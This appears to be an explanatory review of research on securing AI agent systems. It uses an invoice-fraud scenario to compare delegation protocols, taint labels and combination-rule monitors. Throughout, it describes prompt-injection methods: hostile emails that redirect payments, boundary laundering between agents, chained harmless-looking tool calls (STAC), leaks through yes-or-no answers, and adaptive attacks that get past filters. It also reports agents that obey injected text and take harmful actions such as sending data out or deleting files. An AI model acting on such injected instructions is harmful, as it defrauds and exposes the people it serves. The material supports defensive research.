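RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reviewed and approved, while the proposals by Dalugoda, Nelson and McGuinness are individual Internet-Drafts, which no IETF working group has adopted as a standard. A draft expires after at most six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF warns in its standard notice against citing one as anything except work in progress. Nelson's current version expires on 15 December 2026. Dalugoda works for Helixar and Nelson for Authproof, and each company offers software for its own protocol.

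The IETF's WIMSE working group deals with the identity of software services. According to Nelson, its work can establish that a request came from a genuine service, but not that a user authorised it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, treated delegation by agents as a priority problem in a 2025 white paper that Dalugoda cites.

### What agent frameworks leave out

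In a preprint dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi examine how much of this protection agent software already provides. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and test whether the agent is still confined to the authority it received. They derive eight requirements from this, including a chain that leads back to a human grant, authority that only narrows, credentials that work only for their holder, prompt revocation, and access decisions made outside the model.

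Dantuluri and Sundi applied the list to four widely used systems. They ran a real LangGraph program with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 authorization specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight requirements by default and leave developers to implement them. MCP does better because its tokens are short-lived and work for only one server, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent hands over to another, or record the chain of handovers. Some of the finer judgements are uncertain because two tables in the preprint disagree about whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit. Deployed systems can also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% exposed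 tools without any authentication.

None of the nine standards they compared met the whole list either. They judged that token exchange records the chain but only partly ensures that authority narrows, while macaroons do both but only partly tie a token to its holder. So they built a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handover, ties it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. It blocked all four attack scenarios. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions out of 8,100, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The average was low mostly because the delegated tasks were small. The test used no live model, and both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

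One of the four scenarios was the confused deputy. The broker checks the token's signature, holder, revocation status and caveats, so it can stop this misuse only when the action falls outside the delegated scope. A payment to the thief may fall within that scope.

### From a valid signature to an intended payment

Suppose the company adopts all of these measures. On Monday the user signs a receipt for the payments on the list, the authorization server issues the sub-agent a token, and an HDP issuer records every handover. The money goes to the account in the hostile email, and every signature is valid. Somebody could then argue that the user must have wanted the payment:

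1. The signature is valid, so the holder of the key signed.
2. So the person understood the scope.
3. So the payment lies within the scope.
4. So the person wanted this payment.

The best supported of these claims is that the key holder signed, because nobody knows a practical way to forge a modern signature without the key. The claim fails if somebody stole the key or if software used it without its owner's knowledge. Nelson recommends hardware storage for the user's key but doesn't require it. The key holder may also be someone other than the person in question. For example, an authorization server signs OAuth tokens, and an issuer signs HDP records. Dalugoda acknowledges that the issuer's signature on a handover doesn't show that the named agent agreed to it or even knew about it.

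A signature can't show that the signer understood the text. Nelson bans natural language from a receipt's scope fields so that machines can check them. To help users define a scope, the protocol offers a rehearsal in which the agent tries the task in a sandbox and software records what the agent tries to use. The user then reads a plain-language summary but signs the machine-readable scope, which may differ from the summary. HDP can confuse even a careful reader because it lists tools and resources separately. For example, a record that lists one tool for reading, another for writing and two databases doesn't show which database the person allowed an agent to change.

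The user's signature alone can't establish whether the payment is within scope, because the payment didn't exist when the user signed. Some component has to check the payment against the scope in the right record at the time of the action. Dalugoda gives the example of Alice and Carol, who have each authorised an update to the same dataset. If an agent makes Carol's update but records it under Alice's token, it produces a valid record that makes Alice appear responsible. In the invoice task, the payment passes the check because the user authorised payments from the list and this is one of them. If the email had induced the sub-agent to pay on Friday, when the user had forbidden any payment, the same check would have stopped the payment.

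But the user wanted to pay a supplier and wrongly believed that the account belonged to it. Nelson's protocol comes closest to catching the error, with a check that rejects an action if the instruction behind it came from an untrusted source such as a retrieved document. But on Monday the instruction to pay came from the user, and the email supplied only the account number. The check also runs only when the receipt lists trusted sources and the action has a source label. An auditor with the HDP record would find a request to pay the approved invoices, followed by an agent's summary that it was submitting the payments on the list. The auditor would have no reason to suspect drift.

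Signing a more detailed receipt wouldn't help. If the receipt included every account number, the user would have signed for the thief's account, and the company's bank could cite that signature when it refused a refund. Nelson's June version has an optional hash that can confirm that a tool's output matches the receipt, but the check would also pass if both contained the wrong number. The user still wouldn't know where the number came from. Somebody has to record the source on Friday, when the sub-agent copies the number into its table.

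## Tracking where files, messages and results came from

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV-DM, a general vocabulary for recording where things came from. In PROV-DM, an entity is an object with content, such as an email or a file. An activity is something that happens over time, such as drafting a document. An agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the user and the assistant are both agents. Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can derive from another.

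### The history of the payment list

The payment list is an entity. The assistant drafted it on Friday, an activity that used the user's request and the extracted records. The finance sub-agent had extracted those records from the invoice emails, including the one about the changed account. The account number on the list therefore derives from a number in the records, which derives from a number in that email. On Monday, the user's approval and the sub-agent's payment both used the list.

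The record has to track individual fields to be much use here. If it tracks only whole files, it links the list to every invoice email, and an auditor can't tell which line came from the doubtful email.

Wang and colleagues, who base their scheme for agent records on PROV, warn that some links are more reliable than others. The program that runs the agent can log what an activity used or generated, but whether the result depended on a particular input has to be inferred, for example by removing the input and running the step again. Logged use therefore overstates dependence, since the sub-agent may have had thirty emails in its context when it wrote a line that depends on one of them. The links an agent reports itself are the least reliable, because a model can cite a passage it never used. Wang and colleagues also found no reported protection against later tampering in the logging and provenance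 systems they reviewed.

### Labels and how they combine

An auditor can spend hours reading such a graph, but a policy monitor has to decide before each action, so it needs a short summary of the history, which a label can provide. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* gave labels a mathematical form that researchers still use.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this form to AI agents. In the simplest version, an integrity label is either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a confidentiality label is either public ($L$, for low) or secret ($H$, for high). The labels are ordered so that $T \sqsubseteq U$ and $L \sqsubseteq H$, and data with label $\ell$ may flow to a place with label $m$ only if $\ell \sqsubseteq m$. This rule keeps secret data out of public files and untrusted data out of places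 reserved for trusted data, such as the payee field of a payment. It allows public data into secret files and trusted data into places that accept untrusted data.

When a result draws on two inputs, its label is the join ($\sqcup$) of their labels, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two labels have a join and a meet, which is the highest label no higher than either. Agent systems rarely need the meet.

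Suppose the assistant's context holds the supplier's email, which is untrusted and public, and the company's own price list, which is trusted and secret. The label of the context is

$$(U, L) \sqcup (T, H) = (U \sqcup T,\; L \sqcup H) = (U, H)$$

The context is now labeled both untrusted and secret, although neither document had both labels. Labels can also name people, in which case an integrity label lists everyone who may have written the data and a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it.

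| Data | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | outside sender | outside sender, user, bookkeeper |
| Price list | buyer | buyer, user, bookkeeper |
| Context with both | outside sender, buyer | user, bookkeeper |

The join takes the union of the writers and the intersection of the readers. Costa and colleagues use these labels in two policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, must be based on trusted data, and information may be sent through a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is permitted to read the information. With this context, the assistant can't make a payment. It also can't send the supplier a thank-you note, because the supplier is no longer a permitted reader.

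### Why a language model is the hard case

In an ordinary program, software can follow each value separately. If a line of code adds two amounts, the sum depends on those two amounts and on nothing else in memory. A language model gives a tracker no such lines to follow. Any sentence in its context may affect any word of its output, and the output may share no words with the sentence that caused it. The safe rule is therefore to give the output the join of every label in the context:

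$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

This label can rise but never fall as the context grows. One untrusted email near the start of a session marks every later tool call as untrusted, including calls unrelated to the email. Researchers call this label creep. When Costa and colleagues added the safe rule and their policies to a basic agent, its average completion rate on AgentDojo's four task suites fell from 84% to 42%, with no attacks present.

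One approach is to estimate which inputs affected a model's response. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work by Siddiqui and others, who identify the messages that shaped a response and have the model generate it again from those messages alone. The new response can have a lower label because the model didn't see the other messages. But an attacker's text could still affect which messages the system selects. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by keeping such text away from the model that chooses the actions.

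### FIDES: untrusted text stays in variables

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft and describe in an unrefereed preprint, has a planner that tracks taint. The planner queries the model, runs its tool calls and keeps a label for the current context. When a tool returns a result, the planner checks the label of each field. If adding the field would leave the context's label unchanged, the planner shows the field to the model. Otherwise it stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

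On Friday, the assistant's model might see the date of each email and a variable name in place of its body. It could pass that name to a tool, and the planner would insert the content, with its label, just before the call. It could also send the variable and a question to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. To draft the list, the assistant would ask the quarantined model to extract the suppliers, amounts and account numbers, then pass the variable holding the answer to the tool that writes the list. The email bodies would never enter the context that chooses the tools. The assistant could read a variable directly if it had to, but the label of its context would become more restrictive.

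This separation lets a tool call have a different label from its arguments. A policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. Requiring a trusted payee would stop Monday's payment to the thief, if the list still had its label by then. But Costa and colleagues note that the policies in their benchmark don't, in general, check tool arguments. Under a policy that checks only the call's label, an agent could make a payment call from a trusted context using the account number from the email.

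In their test with GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against the basic agent without checks, after the researchers had removed cases that AgentDojo's scoring misjudged. FIDES without checks let 21 through, and FIDES with checks let none through. The basic agent with checks also stopped every attack, so hiding text in variables added no security in this test once the checks were on. What it did was recover some of the legitimate work that the checks would otherwise block:

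| Task suite | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. With the stronger reasoning model o1, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. The paper's smaller figure, a 6.3% loss, is for FIDES against the basic agent when both use o1 and neither has policy checks.

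A careful policy should refuse some of the lost work. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want. In other failures, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made an unnecessary call that raised the label.

Labelling was also easier in this test than it would be for an operator. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but an operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent relied on a large transaction amount, which was labelled trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted subject line. This broke no policy, but if an outsider can choose the amount, it should not be labelled trusted.

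### CaMeL: the plan comes before the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, has passed peer review, according to Wang and colleagues. Its main difference from FIDES is that the model settles the whole plan before any untrusted data arrives. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a preprint that shares one author with the original CaMeL paper, describe the design. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and from these it writes a Python program. For Friday's task, the program might look like this:

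```
emails  = read_inbox(folder="invoices")
records = quarantined_model("Extract supplier, amount, account", emails)
write_payment_list(records)
```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and can check a security policy at each tool call. The quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. The hostile email can put anything into `records`, but it can't add a payment to the program, because the model that wrote the program didn't receive the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent follows a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. A wrong account number doesn't change the plan, so only a policy on the payee could stop a payment to it.

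*AutoDojo*, a preprint by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), tested CaMeL and nine other defences against adaptive attacks. In each of six rounds, a model reviewed which attacks had worked and wrote a new one. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks when there was no attack. Ma and colleagues, who have also developed a rival system, explain that rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker get past a defence that tracks information flow, provided the defence's policies are correct. Correct policies are hard to write for tasks like the invoice task, where the user names the action but leaves details such as the payee to an outside document.

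Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. When every agent ran CaMeL, task completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the program has to process a tool's output before the model has seen any, so the researchers had to add the exact format of every result to the tool descriptions.

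### How a handover can erase a label

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three such agents and asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the records through a database agent and correctly treated them as untrusted. It then put the summary into a message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent wrote a new plan that included the email and sent the applicants' data to the outside address.

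Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. In the invoice task, this could happen on Monday if the assistant pasted the payment list into its request to the finance sub-agent. If the list still contained a sentence from the email, perhaps in a field for payment remarks, the sub-agent would receive it as part of the assistant's instructions.

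Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits the handover into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels, and the privileged model can't see them. For example, the assistant would write "pay the suppliers on the attached list" and attach the list as a variable.

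The researchers adapted AgentDojo to systems of several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate copies used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL scored 3.2 points lower than separate copies did. These results provide little evidence about the newest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed. The researchers also switched off all security policies, so the experiment tested whether an attacker could change the plan, not whether wrong data could cause harm within that plan.

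### NeuroTaint: looking for the flow afterwards

FIDES and CaMeL change how an agent works, and agents complete fewer tasks as a result. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, presents NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log without changing the agent. An operator lists the sources (tools whose results may contain an attacker's text) and the sinks (tools whose use can do harm). NeuroTaint then looks for a path from a source to a sink.

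Where ordinary code moves the data, the log supplies the links, and NeuroTaint joins them into a provenance graph. It also saves labels with memory entries, so the graph can connect Friday's email to Monday's payment. Where the data passes through a model, NeuroTaint has to compare what went in with what came out. It first looks for an exact marker that it added to the source text. It then looks for shared strings, for similar meaning in the text as a whole, and for similar meaning in smaller pieces of it. The string test uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order:

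$$\sigma = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(\text{source}, \text{argument})|}{\min(|\text{source}|, |\text{argument}|)}$$

In the published tests, a score of 0.15 normally counts as a match. If the payment contains a 22-character account number from the email, the score is 22/22, or 1. A correct account number from a legitimate invoice also scores 1, because the audit detects that information has flowed, and a person has to judge whether this caused harm.

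Comparing text can miss some kinds of influence. For example, a web page might persuade an agent to use a different tool without any of the page's words appearing in the tool call. If the other tests find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and has a model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. The confidence score for that prediction is also the model's own estimate.

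Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they wrote themselves. Half were designed so that information from the source would reach or influence the sink. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it was designed to prevent harmful actions. When used as a detector, it treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow, so it also flags harmless research reports that follow a web search.

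Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that a model had paraphrased several times or retrieved later from memory. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the labelled flows. Some of those flows probably never happened, because a stronger model may ignore the attack before it reaches a sink.

The audit takes about a quarter of a second per unit of execution and blocks nothing, so it doesn't reduce the number of tasks completed. However, it would produce its finding about the invoice payment only after the money had been sent.

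### Who may relax a label

A working system needs ways to relax labels deliberately. If labels could only become stricter, nobody could pay an emailed invoice or send a customer a price from a secret list. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label so that more people may read the data. Endorsement relaxes an integrity label so that the system may treat untrusted data as trusted.

The owner of a secret is the natural person to declassify it, and the person responsible for an action should endorse the data behind it. In the invoice task, this would be the user or someone in the finance department. They can also set a rule in advance that code outside the model applies. The agent's own model is a poor choice for either decision because it may have just read text that an attacker wrote to persuade it.

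An attacker who can't remove a label can try to influence the person or program allowed to remove it. Robust declassification partly addresses this by allowing secret data to be released only when the decision comes from a trusted context. Costa and colleagues achieve a form of robust declassification by requiring trusted data for every consequential action, even where they don't enforce the confidentiality policy.

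They also mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after it passes a prompt-injection filter, but warn that relying on such filters would dilute the guarantees. Ma and colleagues found that one filter, PIGuard, stopped every attack from a fixed set on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. If passing the filter made a document trusted, the documents containing these successful attacks would be labelled trusted.

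The preprint *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a model for declassification but isolates it from the conversation. FlowSeal labels private records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When a release needs a judgement about meaning, the separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. It doesn't receive the requests that led to that output, so an attacker can't use those requests to influence it directly. Across eight attacks, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0 and 3.3% of private items. It completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection, so their results don't show what happens if the proposed output contains instructions to the separate model.

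By approving the list on Monday, the user in effect endorses every account number on it. A better approval screen would show the source of each account number and ask the user to endorse the changed one separately. The user could then call the supplier using a phone number from an old contract. The provenance graph should record that call as an activity, along with the person who made it, so that an auditor can see who relaxed the label and why.

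### A handover that returns only yes or no

Suppose that on Monday the assistant asks the finance sub-agent only whether the account numbers on the list belong to the company's suppliers. The sub-agent reads the old email, which claims that the finance department has already verified the new account, and answers "yes". The answer contains nothing that a filter could recognise as the attacker's text.

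The safe rule still correctly labels the sub-agent's output as untrusted, however short it is, because the sub-agent's context held an untrusted email. But if the assistant reads the answer, even an honest "yes", its own context becomes untrusted too, and it can no longer pay anybody.

FIDES adds a data type to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while free text can carry any amount of information. This is endorsement by a rule set in advance. Costa and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that asks whether an email contains a meeting request and, if so, creates a calendar entry. They left the feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its effect there is unknown. They argue that one bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, which seems right because a new instruction can't fit in it. But the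 harm depends on what the bit decides, and an attacker who controls it could still steal money if a "yes" releases a payment.

The limit also applies to each answer separately. An 18-digit account number has $10^{18}$ possible values, slightly fewer than $2^{60}$, so 60 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal one. To prevent this, a policy that accepts single-bit answers would have to count them.

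CaMeL has a form of the same weakness. The privileged model might write a program that pays if the sub-agent's answer about the email is yes and waits if it is no. Both branches were in the plan before the sub-agent read the email, so control-flow integrity holds whichever one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation. NeuroTaint would have to use its causal test to predict whether the payment would have gone ahead without the email.

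Bits can also leak secrets to an attacker. Shim and colleagues had an attacker ask an agent to clean up a shared page that mixed real private records with invented ones. The agent refused to delete some entries, and the attacker could tell from the refusals which records were real.

It would be safer to check the payment with ordinary code than with the model. The code can compare each account number with the company's supplier register. Strictly speaking, the result is still untrusted, because one of the numbers came from the email. But an attacker can get a match only by supplying the registered number, which sends the money to the right place, so it is reasonable for a policy to endorse a match. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the sub-agent's "yes", which an attacker might obtain for any account. The comparison fails, however, if the sub-agent copied the new number into the register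 on Friday.

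## Combinations of permitted actions that cause harm

Updating a supplier's account details in the register and paying the account on file are both ordinary finance work, and a company could sensibly let the finance sub-agent do either. But if the agent does both because of one email, whoever wrote the email can direct the payment to their own account.

A monitor that checks one action at a time has a set $P$ of permitted actions, and it lets a run $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ proceed as long as every $a_i$ is in $P$. Harm by combination arises when there is a set

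$$H = \{h_1, \dots, h_k\} \subseteq P, \qquad k \ge 2$$

such that a run does the harm if it includes all of $H$ but not if any member is missing. This monitor can prevent the harm only by removing some $h_i$ from $P$, which also stops every legitimate task that needs that action. A combination rule leaves $P$ alone and forbids the set, so the verdict on the last action depends on the earlier ones.

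The same two actions are harmless when the supplier really has changed banks, so a rule has to describe the harmful runs precisely enough to exclude the harmless ones.

### The Chinese Wall and the rule of two

Financial firms had this problem long before AI agents existed. An adviser may work for either of two competing banks, but one who has read both banks' files can use one bank's secrets to help the other. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash mathematically formalized the usual remedy, the Chinese Wall. In their model, an adviser's permissions depend on what the adviser has already read. The model groups files by company and groups competing companies into conflict classes. An adviser may start with any company in a class, but after reading that company's files may not read those of its competitors.

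Brewer and Nash also saw that two people could defeat the rule together. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Bank A and an oil company, and another can read the files of Bank B and the same oil company. If the first analyst copies Bank A's secrets into the oil company's files, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that stops people from writing to one company's files if they can read another company's confidential data. Muruaga points out that the Chinese Wall restricts access to objects, while agents also need limits on combinations of actions, and that it does not model authority passing through several agents.

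In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a simpler test for AI agents. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, extends the idea beyond data theft. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

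The finance sub-agent has all three of Meta's properties, since it reads strangers' emails, holds payment credentials and can move money. An operator can check this before the agent starts, without recording any history. But the test is coarse, because any assistant that reads and answers email also has all three. Splitting the properties among several agents gives little protection if those agents pass messages to one another, as Brewer and Nash's two analysts did through the oil company's file.

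### Chains of harmless-looking steps

An agent might notice by itself that a series of requests is heading towards harm. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from AWS AI Labs and UC Berkeley, tested this with chains of tool calls in which every step but the last looks harmless. In one example, the attacker asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

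To build the chains, a model planned two to six tool calls that led to a harmful goal. A second component ran each call in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed, and a third wrote plausible user requests for every call except the last. This produced 483 chains. The researchers gave each agent the earlier requests and calls as a conversation that had already taken place, and an attacker model then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call. The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight models. Only Magistral-Small was below 90%, at 77.8%, which Li and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to complete the requests.

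These figures probably overstate the danger from combinations. The attacker is the user, who knows the tools and data in detail, and the agents never chose the earlier steps. On 390 of the chains, the full attack succeeded in 95.1% of cases and a single request for the same goal, with no history, succeeded in 72.8%, so the harmless-looking earlier steps added about 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results, and the researchers leave human validation to later work. On a set of 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover the data, the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of cases, and in 12.5% without chains prepared in advance.

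A defence that prompted GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call helped only briefly. It reduced the attack success rate from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first turn, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, tested agents on 2,653 tasks that involve repairing or completing something in a workspace. Each step looks legitimate, but the only valid way to finish the task causes harm. Between 20.4% and 82.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the agent software, according to a model that judged the full runs. Kimi-K2 did harm in 71.1% of tasks in OpenClaw and 24.6% in Claude Code. The order was reversed for its successor, Kimi-K2.5, which did harm in 50.0% of tasks in OpenClaw and 78.3% in Claude Code. An operator therefore can't rely on either the model or the agent software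 to recognise a harmful combination of steps, which is a reason to have a policy monitor do it.

### Forbidding pairs and sequences

Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain (APC) forbids certain combinations of action types, and each agent inherits the forbidden combinations of the agent before it. The operator assigns every tool a type, such as "read", "write" or "send outside", and the monitor records which types the agents use during a session and in what order. A pair rule forbids two types from both occurring in a session, in either order. A sequence rule forbids a longer series of types in a given order, even if other actions come in between.

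Sequence rules catch some attacks that avoid every forbidden pair. If the operator forbids an agent from both reading data and sending data outside, an attacker can still have the agent read a secret, write it into another document and send that document to an internal account. A rule against "read, write, send internally", in that order, stops this. The rule would also stop an employee's agent from reading a report, writing a summary and sending it to a colleague, unless the operator uses narrower action types.

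Muruaga proves a Composition Soundness theorem for pair rules. If every harmful outcome on the operator's list requires at least one pair of action types that the rules forbid, then no sequence of actions that the monitor admits can produce any of those outcomes.

The proof is by contradiction. If an admitted sequence produced a listed outcome, it would contain actions of both types in some forbidden pair $\{t_i, t_j\} \in X$. When the agent proposed the later of the two actions, the monitor's record already contained the other type, so the monitor would have refused it. A similar argument covers sequence rules.

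The premises of the theorem are harder to satisfy than the proof suggests:

- **The rule set must be complete.** If an agent can leak data by email or through a web form, theft doesn't require either route in particular. The operator has to treat each route as a separate outcome and forbid a pair for each. The theorem does not cover an outcome that nobody listed, such as the loss of the last copy of a patent application.
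- **The monitor must check actions one at a time.** Suppose one sub-agent proposes to read the price list while another proposes to send an email. If the monitor checks both proposals before recording either, it finds no forbidden pair and admits both. Parallel agents therefore have to queue for the check.
- **The rules must stay fixed during the session.** APC does let the user's statement of intent lift a pair rule if it explicitly authorises both types of action, but only before the session starts. The theorem then covers only the pairs that remain.

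That exception may apply to the invoice task, because a user who asks an agent to read the invoices and pay them has authorised both actions. The rule against combining them may then lapse in the session where it is needed. Sequence rules have no such exception, but both kinds of rule cover only the current session, so neither stops an attack that reads data on Friday and sends it in a new session on Monday.

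### What the combination rules stopped

Muruaga tested the rules on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent without running a live model. His program took the tool call that the benchmark had already filled in and checked whether the monitor would allow the attacker's call after it. Without rules, every attack therefore counts as successful.

| Type of attack | Cases | No rules | One pair missing | Complete rules |
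|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 544 | 100% | 39.9% | 0% |
| Direct harm | 510 | 100% | 82.0% | 60.4% |

Omitting one pair of actions from the rules let two-fifths of the thefts through, so completeness matters in practice. The direct-harm attacks that succeeded despite the complete rules needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. Rules against combinations cannot stop such attacks, which would require checking the action's details.

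Assigning a tool to the wrong type can also let attacks through. In another set of attacks, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because Muruaga's classifier had labelled two kinds of data-export tool as "write". With the correct label, an existing rule would have blocked these attacks.

Muruaga tested APC on 609 AgentDojo pairings of a user's task with an attack. He inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the attack would have led the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make that call itself. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without APC, depending on the type of task, and never with it. With APC, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or bookings.

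Only the reduction in data theft provides much evidence about combination rules, because the other two reductions came mainly from a separate check that compares each action with the user's stated intent. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four were able to delete files because no rule forbade combining reading with deleting.

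The full system also made agents less useful. Across 949 pairings of tasks and attacks, task completion fell by 8.6 points with simulated approvals and 13.9 points without them. With approvals, completion fell by 13.0 points on Slack tasks but hardly changed on travel tasks. Muruaga does not separate the loss caused by the combination rules from the loss caused by APC's other checks.

### Following what could have influenced an action

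A pair rule treats any two actions in a session as connected, even if different agents took them for unrelated reasons. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, preprint) presents FORGE, a monitor that considers only the earlier events that could have influenced an action.

FORGE uses the happens-before relation, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978 for networks of computers without a shared clock. An event $u$ happens before an event $v$, written $u \prec v$, if the same party produced $u$ and then $v$, if the producer of $v$ had already received $u$ as a message, or if $v$ is the result of a tool call $u$. The relation is transitive, so $u \prec v$ and $v \prec w$ give $u \prec w$. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, even if a log lists one first.

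FORGE stores these links in a graph. Before an action takes effect, the monitor follows the links backwards to find everything that could have influenced the action. FORGE treats each model response as depending on every message in the model's context, because it doesn't try to work out which ones mattered. Within a single agent, this is no more precise than labelling an output with everything the model has read. The method is more precise when agents have separate contexts.

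Operators write FORGE's rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The rule against data theft needs five lines:

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- Tainted(x), HasSecret(x), ExternalSend(x).
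```

The second and fourth lines pass each mark from one event to the next, however long the chain. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if the message's history includes both untrusted input and secret data. This applies Willison's test to the history of one action instead of the abilities of a whole agent.

Suppose the hostile email in the invoice task also asks for the company's secret price list, and the assistant tries to send the list. Before opening the inbox, the assistant had asked a third agent to email the office's opening hours to a customer.

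| Event | What happens | Follows directly from | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | The user makes the request | | No | No |
| $e_2$ | The assistant asks the third agent to send the opening hours | $e_1$ | No | No |
| $e_3$ | The inbox returns the hostile email | $e_2$ | Yes | No |
| $e_4$ | The file store returns the price list | $e_3$ | Yes | Yes |
| $e_5$ | The assistant tries to email the price list to the attacker | $e_4$ | Yes | Yes |
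| $e_6$ | The third agent tries to email the opening hours | $e_2$ | No | No |

The operator has marked inbox messages as untrusted and the price list as sensitive, which makes $e_3$ tainted and $e_4$ secret. The assistant fetched the price list after reading the email, so $e_4$ is also tainted. Both marks pass to $e_5$, an external message, so FORGE blocks it. The opening hours can be sent because $e_6$ depends only on $e_1$ and $e_2$, even if it is the last event in the log. If the assistant had contacted the third agent after opening the price list, its request would have carried both marks and FORGE would have blocked the opening hours too.

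The same rule wouldn't stop the payment to the thief, because a payment isn't a message and need not involve a secret. Blocking every tainted payment would stop the company from paying any emailed invoice, and an exception for approved payments would allow the payment to the thief on Monday.

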